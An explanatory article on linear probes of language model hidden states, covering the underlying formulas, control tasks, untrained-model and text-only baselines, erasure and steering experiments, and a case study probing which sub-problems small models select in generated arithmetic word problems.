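# Linear probes on hidden states: detecting sub-problems, memorised facts and user intent in language models

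## What is a linear probe, and what does it read?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to find out what information they carry. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make that prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which have no obvious meaning to a person. Researchers pick a property, such as whether a sentence is true, and test whether a weighted sum of these numbers predicts it. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers have used probes to look for the step of a problem that a model is working on, facts it has memorised, and what its user is asking for.

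### Hidden states

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's starting vector (a list of numbers) in a table. Each layer then updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. In that model, a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers.

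A layer does two things to a state. Its attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how the state at "is" in "The capital of France is" comes to depend on the word "France". Its other step, a small network with the name MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's state separately. Both steps add a vector to the state and keep the old contents in the sum:

new state = old state + attention's vector + MLP's vector

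After the last layer, the model takes the final token's state and computes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary (it multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results). It then converts these dot products into probabilities for the next token.

Although each layer adds vectors to the hidden state, the process as a whole isn't linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note on the running sum at each token, explains that each added vector depends on the current state in a non-linear way. A small change to an early state therefore changes what all the later layers add, and no simple rule gives the final result. Since the addition doesn't guarantee that linear tools will work, it takes an experiment to find out whether a weighted sum can recover a property from a hidden state.

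### The formula

Let h be a hidden state. A probe for a yes-or-no property has one weight for each coordinate of h, which together make up a vector w, and one offset b:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid squeezes the score w·h + b into the range from 0 to 1, and the result, p, is the probability that the property holds. In a toy model whose states have two coordinates, a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5 gives the state h = (1.0, 0.4) a score of 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, so p = sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states. The score rises as a state moves along w and stays the same if the state moves at right angles to it.

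Training means finding a good w and b from labelled examples. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which charges −log p when the property holds and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't. The state above costs 0.29 if its true label is "yes" and 1.39 if it is "no", so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Training lowers the average cost plus a penalty on large weights:

loss = average cross-entropy + λ‖w‖²

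Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the researcher sets λ. If the label is "yes", one training step (of size 1, ignoring the penalty) moves w to (2.25, −0.90) and b to −0.25, which raises the probability for the same state from 0.75 to 0.84.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights. With only a thousand training examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalising large weights limits this kind of fitting, and testing the probe on new examples shows whether it has happened.

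For a property with K possible values, such as which of several operations a problem calls for, the vector w becomes a matrix W with one row per class, and p = softmax(Wh + b). Softmax raises e to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their total, so the K probabilities add up to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes in this form to study networks that classify images. They put a probe at every layer and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. They also pointed out that the training problem is convex, which means it has no local minima worse than the best solution, so the quality of the result doesn't depend on the starting point.

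### Directions without training

A researcher can also get a direction by subtraction. Average the hidden states of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the two positive states in a toy dataset average (1.2, 0.2) and the two negative ones average (0.1, 0.8), the difference-in-means direction is (1.1, −0.6). Its dot product with the state (1.0, 0.4) is 0.86. This is above 0.415, the value for the midpoint between the averages, so the probe classifies the state as positive.

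Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a reason for sometimes preferring difference-in-means to a trained probe. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two aren't perpendicular. Training tilts w to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, which can help classification but means that w no longer points along truth. In the averages, the unrelated feature mostly cancels out. On Llama-2 models, they found that difference-in-means directions classified about as well as trained ones and had more effect on the output when they intervened along them. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on true and false statements and finds trained linear probes the most accurate, with difference-in-means reasonable and a non-linear probe weaker. The choice therefore depends partly on whether one wants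 a detector or a direction to intervene on.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed this into a broader programme called "representation reading". They wrote prompts that varied in some concept, such as the amount of happiness in a scenario, and asked the model about it. They then collected the hidden states and fitted a linear model, mostly without labels. To do this, they paired the prompts, subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, and took the direction along which these differences varied most (their first principal component). Typically, 5 to 128 examples were enough.

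### Running a study

The first decision is what to predict, and it can determine whether a probe succeeds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied, trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the layers they probed. The first probes did poorly because of their labels, even though the board position was linearly decodable.

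The next step is to collect examples. To study truth, Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" alongside false ones of the same form, and added arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52". Keeping the form constant matters because a probe will use any difference that separates the classes. If all the true statements were short, the probe could separate them by length, which would be a confound. The researcher then runs each example through the frozen model, saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, trains the probe on part of the collection and tests it on the rest, commonly with an 80/20 split.

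Many studies report the test result as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positives score 1.1 and 0.3 and two negatives score 0.5 and −0.7. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe orders almost every pair backwards, which is a sign that it has found a difference between the two classes. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset b doesn't affect it, and a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is too low.

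### Which token, which layer

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole input, which is why Poulis and colleagues probe there. Marks and Tegmark probe the punctuation mark that ends the statement, and found its state cleaner than the last word's. States at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or false. Zou and colleagues got good results both at the last token of a prompt and at the token that names the concept.

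The best layer to probe depends on the kind of model. In the image networks that Alain and Bengio studied, deeper layers were almost always better. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. In language models the best layer is often near the middle. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest that by mid-depth a model has discarded low-level noise but kept most of the useful content, while the final layer specialises in the training objective. That would also account for the contrast with image networks. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the classes that the networks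 were trained to output, whereas a language model is trained to output the next token and uses the truth or topic of a sentence only to help predict it.

"The middle" is only a rough guide, because different properties become decodable at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues could decode the truth of simple geographical statements almost perfectly from about layer 4, but the truth of arithmetic statements only much later. However, when they applied probes from layers 4 to 10, trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", to statements with "not", the AUROC dropped to about 0. The probes had picked up something closer to whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth of the original statements but is the opposite of the truth when "not" is added. Probes from middle layers handled both kinds of statement. Reporting only the best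 layer's result on the original test set would hide this failure in the early layers.

### Why a property should lie along a direction

The expectation that weighted sums will work is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the hidden state and each c is the vector for one concept that the state encodes. There can be far more concepts than coordinates, because a high-dimensional space has room for huge numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover every feature.

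Part of the hypothesis is true by construction, at the last layer. The probability of a next token y is proportional to exp(h·u_y), where u_y is the stored vector for y. Divide the probability of "king" by that of "queen" and take the logarithm:

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h·(u_king − u_queen)

The right-hand side is a linear probe with w = u_king − u_queen and no offset, so any property that amounts to a choice between two next tokens is linear in the final state. For one direction to represent gender in general, u_king − u_queen must also be parallel to u_man − u_woman, which depends on training. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved in a simplified model of language that next-token prediction and gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together push such differences towards being parallel. They confirmed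 some of the predictions on Llama-2.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) explains the success of linear probes by the transformer's architecture. Parts of the transformer, including the final readout, can only pick up information linearly, so whatever passes through them has to lie in a fixed subspace. The paper's theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only features that a linear readout can already recover. Saurez, Lee and Har also trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output with a non-linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states managed about 20%, so a low probe score doesn't show that a model lacks the information. In other training runs, the model happened to arrive at a regular circular arrangement of the numbers, and the probe worked.

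Perfectly parallel directions seem to be rare. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measured how closely a concept's direction in one context aligns with its direction in another, such as square versus circle among red shapes and among blue ones. If α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, a probe trained on red shapes misclassifies blue ones at a rate of roughly Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how well separated the blue classes are. With k = 2, perfect alignment gives about 2% errors, α = 0.5 gives 16%, and α = 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing. This angle may explain much of the trouble that probes have with new kinds of data.

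Lee and colleagues also list exceptions. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures, so it is false that every feature is a direction. The weaker claim that some features are directions is almost certain to hold. They therefore recommend stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time, which is also the most that a single probe can test. They add that the proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has yet explained the mismatch. For the layers that people probe most often, the argument for assuming linearity is still mainly that the assumption tends to work in practice.

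### Present, computed, used

A probe only reads hidden states, but two other techniques change them. In activation patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. For example, Marks and Tegmark took states from a prompt stating that Toronto is in Canada, put them into an otherwise identical prompt about Chicago, and recorded how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

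Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden states while the model generates text, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v represents honesty, for example, the model's answers should become more honest as α increases.

When a probe succeeds, people often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the information is present, in the sense that a linear probe can decode it on new examples. This claim is weaker than it seems because, as Alain and Bengio stress, a layer never adds information about the input. The same sentence always has the same truth value, so in the strict information-theoretic sense the label is already in the raw text. Layers differ in how easily a simple classifier can extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same image file. The dump holds at least as much information, but only the photograph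 would let a person recognise the lion in time to react.

Showing that the model computed the property takes more evidence than an accurate probe. For example, a probe that separates arithmetic questions from all others might do just as well on the starting vectors, before any layer has run, because the digits are in the prompt. Even an improvement over the input isn't conclusive. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network, because random transformations of data can make classes easier to separate. It therefore helps to compare the result with probes on the input and on an untrained network, and to run control tasks, which use random labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

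A probe's accuracy is no evidence for the strongest claim, that the model uses the information to produce its output. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Google's Gemma-2-9B a task with nested brackets. Probes on hidden states from the end of each written reasoning step recovered how many brackets were open with 82.0% accuracy. The text may have supplied some of that information, which would leave open whether the model computed it, but the model still got 0.0% of its final answers right.

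To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the model's hidden states. Zou and colleagues describe three kinds of intervention. Researchers can strengthen or suppress activity along a direction to see whether behaviour follows, remove it to see whether performance drops, or restore it after removal to see whether performance recovers. In a patching experiment, Marks and Tegmark found that the states over a statement's last word and full stop affected whether the model judged the statement true. Because patching also transfers any other information in those states, they then shifted states along the truth direction alone, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

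## How can you tell whether a probe's success says anything about the model?

A probe may score 97% because the model has worked out the relevant information, because the probe learned the task during its own training, or because the prompt contains cues that any text classifier could use. Accuracy alone doesn't separate these explanations, so researchers compare the probe with predictors that lack one of these possible sources of accuracy. Only interventions can show whether the model also uses the information.

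### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a score a probe can earn by memorising. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other tags. The hidden states came from ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

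| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the larger probe can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises labels, but to a lesser extent.

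Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a different kind of problem from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags and looked like the least selective of those compared, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must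 come from the probe alone. Hidden states carry the identity of the word, which is what the control task requires. Selectivity therefore depends partly on the hidden states, so it is best used to compare probes on the same layer.

The random labels should also match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama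 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

### Untrained models and description length

Another baseline keeps the labels but replaces the model with one whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show regions responding to the emotions of people in photographs. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Using 300 sentences from IMDb, a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance even when BERT's weights were random. A random network scrambles its input but keeps much of the information in it.

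How much of the model to randomise depends on the question. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced everything above them with random matrices. Part-of-speech probes reached 91.3% accuracy on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the randomised network and 97.8% on the real one. The real network added 6.5 points to its word vectors, and random mixing of neighbouring words could account for 4.4 of them.

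Since accuracies bunch together near the top, Voita and Titov also measured how hard the probe had to work. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits: 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so they build it together. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

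description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given a probe trained on the earlier blocks)

If the states are well organised with respect to the label, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the total description length is small. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was much shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits, against 302 for the random ones). Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer, and accuracy was misleading in eight of them, while description length was misleading in none. Description length also separated the trained network from the randomised one more clearly than accuracy did, at 192 kilobits against 294.

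### A linear probe can add

Choosing a linear probe limits memorising, but it doesn't prevent the probe from computing. Suppose a hidden state h encodes two digits linearly, so that u·h = a and v·h = b for some vectors u and v, and suppose the model never adds them. A probe for the sum has one class for each k from 0 to 18. Let class k have the weights 2k(u + v) and the offset −k²:

score of k = 2k(u + v)·h − k² = 2k(a + b) − k²

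The score for class k, 2k(a + b) − k², is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant, so the probe is linear. The score also equals (a + b)² − (k − (a + b))². The first term is the same for every class, and the second is zero when k = a + b and positive otherwise, so the correct sum always gets the highest score. With a = 2 and b = 3, the classes 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The probe gets all 100 pairs of digits right, even though the model supplied only the digits.

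A control task wouldn't reveal this. If the state holds just the two digits, a linear probe can't learn a random label for each pair, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the states genuinely encode the property, but in this example they encode only the digits needed to compute it.

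A more informative test would be to train the same probe on the digits a and b themselves and see whether it does equally well. Another is to choose a target that a linear probe can't compute from a and b, such as the last digit of their sum. To predict that correctly, the probe would have to score class 0 above class 5 for both 0 + 0 and 6 + 4. Because its scores are linear, it would then also score class 0 above class 5 at the midpoint, 3 + 2, where the correct answer is 5. If a linear probe does predict the last digit from the hidden state, the state must contain something other than the two separate digits.

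The problem extends beyond sums. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that the number of unclosed brackets in a text is the count of opening brackets minus the count of closing ones, so a linear probe can compute it from any state that holds those counts.

### Weak probes and strong probes

The best-known dispute over how powerful a probe should be concerns Othello-GPT, the small Othello transformer described earlier. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this model, which has 8 layers and 512 numbers per hidden state, to continue lists of moves. It saw 20 million randomly played games but had no access to the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without games that open at square C5 still made only 0.02% illegal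 predictions.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. They avoided the simpler question of whether a square was occupied, because that is a linear function of the moves played. Linear probes never got below 20% error, hardly better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. These results suggested that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly.

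*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board once the pieces were relabelled "mine" and "yours". "Mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. To recover a piece's colour from these labels, a probe must check whether ownership and turn match, which a weighted sum can't do but a small hidden layer can. The non-linear probe for colour was therefore probably computing this step itself.

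People who prefer linear probes take this as a reason to distrust anything stronger. But the linear probe succeeded only after somebody guessed the right labels. With the old labels, it would have suggested that the model barely represented the board. More recently, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions while the model was still writing its chain of thought. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85% accuracy, slightly above chance. A probe that uses attention to combine information from many tokens reached 87.98%. When trained on random labels, the attention probe reached only 28.24%.

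The random labels rule out memorising as an explanation for the 87.98%, but the attention probe could still have pieced the answer together from reasoning spread over many tokens, just as the adding probe pieces together a sum. A strong probe is a good way to find out whether information is available at all. A linear probe is better evidence that the model has already put that information together, provided the probe couldn't compute the target from simpler contents of the state.

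### Would the text alone have been enough?

An input-only baseline is a classifier that uses the prompt but none of the hidden states. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which follows how moral distinctions become decodable as a language model trains, uses a classifier based on TF-IDF, a word count that gives less weight to common words. For one of its moral datasets, the hidden-state probe has to beat this classifier by at least 10 percentage points. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use, and compared its probes with rules based on prompt length or the presence of special tokens. Such rules can reveal whether differences in format could explain a probe's success.

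If a probe outperforms a classifier trained on word counts, that rules out only the shortcuts that word counts can detect. A classifier that reads the whole text, such as a separate small language model, is a harder baseline to beat, but it may do well by solving the same problem as the probed model. If it matches the probe, the probe may still be a useful detector that takes little compute, but the probe's score no longer shows that the probed model has worked anything out.

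An output baseline tests whether the model's answer already reveals what the probe finds. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's hidden states and asks the model which it was. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt picks among the same nine options. Both are scored on the same trials, so a higher score for the probe would mean that information reached the hidden states but not the answer. The comparison is fair only if the question is well worded, since a bad prompt lowers the model's score and makes the probe look better by comparison.

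### Removing a property

If a model relies on a property, deleting that property from its hidden states should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common class. They then had BERT predict words from its altered last-layer states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

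BERT initially predicted 94.1% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in its input. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced this to 61.9%, while the random control left it at 89.7%. A probe could tell where phrases start with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common class, yet removing that information left word prediction at 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removal reduced word prediction. These results don't show that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries, however. When it had to predict hidden words, as it was trained to do, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, against 0.4 for the random control.

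The method can also remove too much. For grammatical relations between words, it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% after random deletion, so little of the damage can be attributed to losing grammatical information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated this type of experiment and found that random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two out of three cases, but never did with two more precise methods.

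One of those methods comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. One direction of the proof is simple. A linear probe's average score over a class's examples equals its score on their average state, so classes with the same average state get the same average scores. With the usual loss functions, variation around those averages cannot reduce the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible. For part of speech in BERT, this removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for twenty rounds of the older procedure.

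The guarantee covers loss but not ranking, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC. For example, if every negative example scores 0 and the positives score 1, 1, 1 and −3, both classes average 0, but a random positive outranks a random negative three times out of four. Non-linear information can also survive, and the later layers of a transformer could use it because they are non-linear.

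The LEACE paper also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces had no effect. An earlier erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the choice of method more than doubled the apparent importance of grammar. Even LEACE may do unintended damage. It raised Pythia-12B's loss to 3.20, but a model that had lost only its grammar should do at least as well as a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.66.

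Many studies delete only the single direction w that the probe found. Jiang shows why this can fail. Suppose a state stores a yes-or-no value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. Performance collapses if later layers used the first coordinate, even though the information is still there, but if they used the second, performance doesn't change and the property looks unimportant. The averages of the two classes differ along (1, 1), so deleting that direction, as LEACE would, removes both copies.

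In small models trained to track a running state, Jiang found that probes retrained after one direction was deleted recovered their original accuracy in every case checked. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting directions until probes failed, or until a limit of 100 out of 128, reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. In one training run, though, the probes fell to chance after 23 deletions and the model still solved the task, so it didn't need the linear form of the information at that layer.

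### Changing a property

Researchers can also set a property to a different value, rather than delete it, and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's hidden states until their probe predicted a different piece on one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

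This is close to the best possible evidence that the model uses the board information, because its moves changed in the specific way the altered board required. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout. But the board doesn't fully explain how Othello-GPT plays. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may have a simpler way to find moves when few squares are empty.

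Such clean results are not typical. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers to continue series in which y = wx, with w fixed within each series but never stated. Probes could decode w from the larger models, often linearly. The researchers then tried to set w to 0.5 in the hidden states and checked which value the outputs implied. The intervention fully succeeded in 4 models, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. A failure may mean that the intervention was too crude. The model may also get the right answer without computing w, by using y₂ = y₁ × (x₂/x₁).

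### Steering against random directions

Adding any large vector to a model's hidden states will change its behaviour, so a steering experiment needs to show that its vector has more effect than others of the same length. The simplest control is a random vector, but it is a weak one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically around 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so a random vector barely changes the hidden states along any particular direction the model uses.

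*SteerCheck* (2026) compares the steering direction with two harder alternatives as well. One is a random direction within the eight dimensions along which the hidden states vary most. The other repeats the construction of the steering vector with the meaning scrambled: it takes the difference dᵢ within each pair of contrasting examples, flips its sign at random, and averages the results,

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1.

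Randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference keeps everything about the method except the consistent link to the label. With few pairs, though, the resulting vector can still resemble the original. With four pairs, all the signs agree one time in eight, which gives the steering vector itself or its exact opposite.

Even a direction that beats random ones may not represent the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared difference-in-means directions with five random vectors of equal length. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer format and about zero when the researchers reversed how the answers were encoded. The comparison with random vectors showed that the original effect was real, but only the reversed format showed that the effect depended on how the model had to answer.

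### A checklist

These questions are worth putting to any study that uses a probe:

- How well does the same probe do on random labels, and do those labels match the shortcut one would worry about?
- What does it score on the starting vectors and on an untrained copy of the model?
- Could a weighted sum build the target from simpler things in the state, as with a + b?
- Does a classifier that sees only the text do as well? Does the model's own answer?
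- If the probe failed, did anyone try other labels, other tokens or a stronger probe?
- After a deletion, can a newly trained probe still find the property, and how much harm does a random deletion of the same size do?
- When researchers change the property, does the output change in the way the new value predicts, and does that hold in a different answer format?

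## Can a probe tell which sub-problems a model has singled out?

Word problems often contain more information than the answer requires, so an efficient solver has to pick out the relevant sub-problems. To check whether a language model does this before it starts writing, researchers need a complete list of each problem's sub-problems, including those a good solution leaves out. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated millions of school arithmetic problems with such lists. They trained small models from scratch on these problems and probed the models for six properties of the quantities in the problems.

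### Problems with a known structure

One of their examples asks how many backpacks Central High has. It involves eight quantities:

| Quantity | Rule | Value | Does the answer require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: daypacks per dance studio | 17 | 17 | Yes |
| W: messenger backpacks per film studio | 13 | 13 | Yes |
| B: film studios at Central High | p + W | 7 | Yes |
| g: daypacks per film studio | 12 + W + B | 9 | Yes |
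| w: backpacks per film studio | g + W (unstated) | 22 | Yes |
| c: backpacks at Central High | B × w (unstated) | 16 | It is the answer |
| F: film studios at Riverview High | 5 × (w + p) | 11 | No |
| D: dance studios at Riverview High | w + W + g + c | 14 | No |

The arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, and 17 + 13 gives 7. A dependency graph has an arrow from each quantity to the ones computed from it. Tracing the arrows back from c leads to B and w, then to g and W, and finally to p, but never to F or D.

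The prompt gives the stated rules in random order. The rules for w and c are missing, so the model has to learn from many other problems that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks. In the training data, a solution follows each problem and computes only the quantities the answer requires, one per sentence and in a workable order.

Ye and colleagues made sure that no solution template, the pattern of steps that remains when the names and numbers are removed, appeared in both training and testing. The templates would also be hard to memorise. Problems with 15 arithmetic operations have at least 7 billion of them, and those with 21 have at least 90 trillion, while the main model had roughly 100 million weights, about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

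The model solved 99% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on, counting only solutions in which every step was right. It had trained on problems with at most 21 operations, but it still solved 84% of problems with 32 operations. At the time, GPT-4o was close to guessing on a simplified version of the problems with 11 or more operations.

The model almost never included an unneeded quantity in its solutions to ordinary test problems, so it must select quantities somehow. It could select them one at a time as it writes. Ye and colleagues used probes to test whether the full selection was available earlier.

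### Six properties

The examples below describe the moment when the solution has just computed w, so that only c remains:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The answer requires A | True of g, false of F |
| Depends on | Computing A requires B, directly or through other quantities | c depends on p |
| Already known | The solution has computed A | True of w, false of c |
| Value | A number from 0 to 22, or a 24th class if A isn't known yet | 22 for w |
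| Computable next | The solution has everything required to compute A | True of c and F |
| Needed and computable next | Both conditions hold | True of c only |

The researchers probed "depends on" at the end of the rules, before the question, and "needed" at the end of the question. They probed the other four properties between sentences of the solution.

### V-probing

An ordinary probe has one fixed label, such as whether a statement is true. Here the label depends on which quantity the researcher asks about, and there are around 100,000 possible names. Instead of training a separate probe for each, Ye and colleagues put the name into the model's input. They call the method V-probing, with V for "variable":

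1. Cut the problem off at the point of interest, such as the end of the question.
2. Append a start marker, a description of the quantity and an end marker. For "depends on", append two descriptions.
3. Run the text through the frozen model and take the last layer's hidden state at the end marker.
4. Train a linear classifier on that state, along with a small change to the model's input embeddings (the table of starting vectors).

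The change to the embeddings is there because the model has never seen text in this format. It has the form

E′ = E + UV

where E is the original table, with one row of 768 numbers per token, U has eight columns and V has eight rows. This is a rank-8 update, which means that every token's vector can shift only along the same eight directions.

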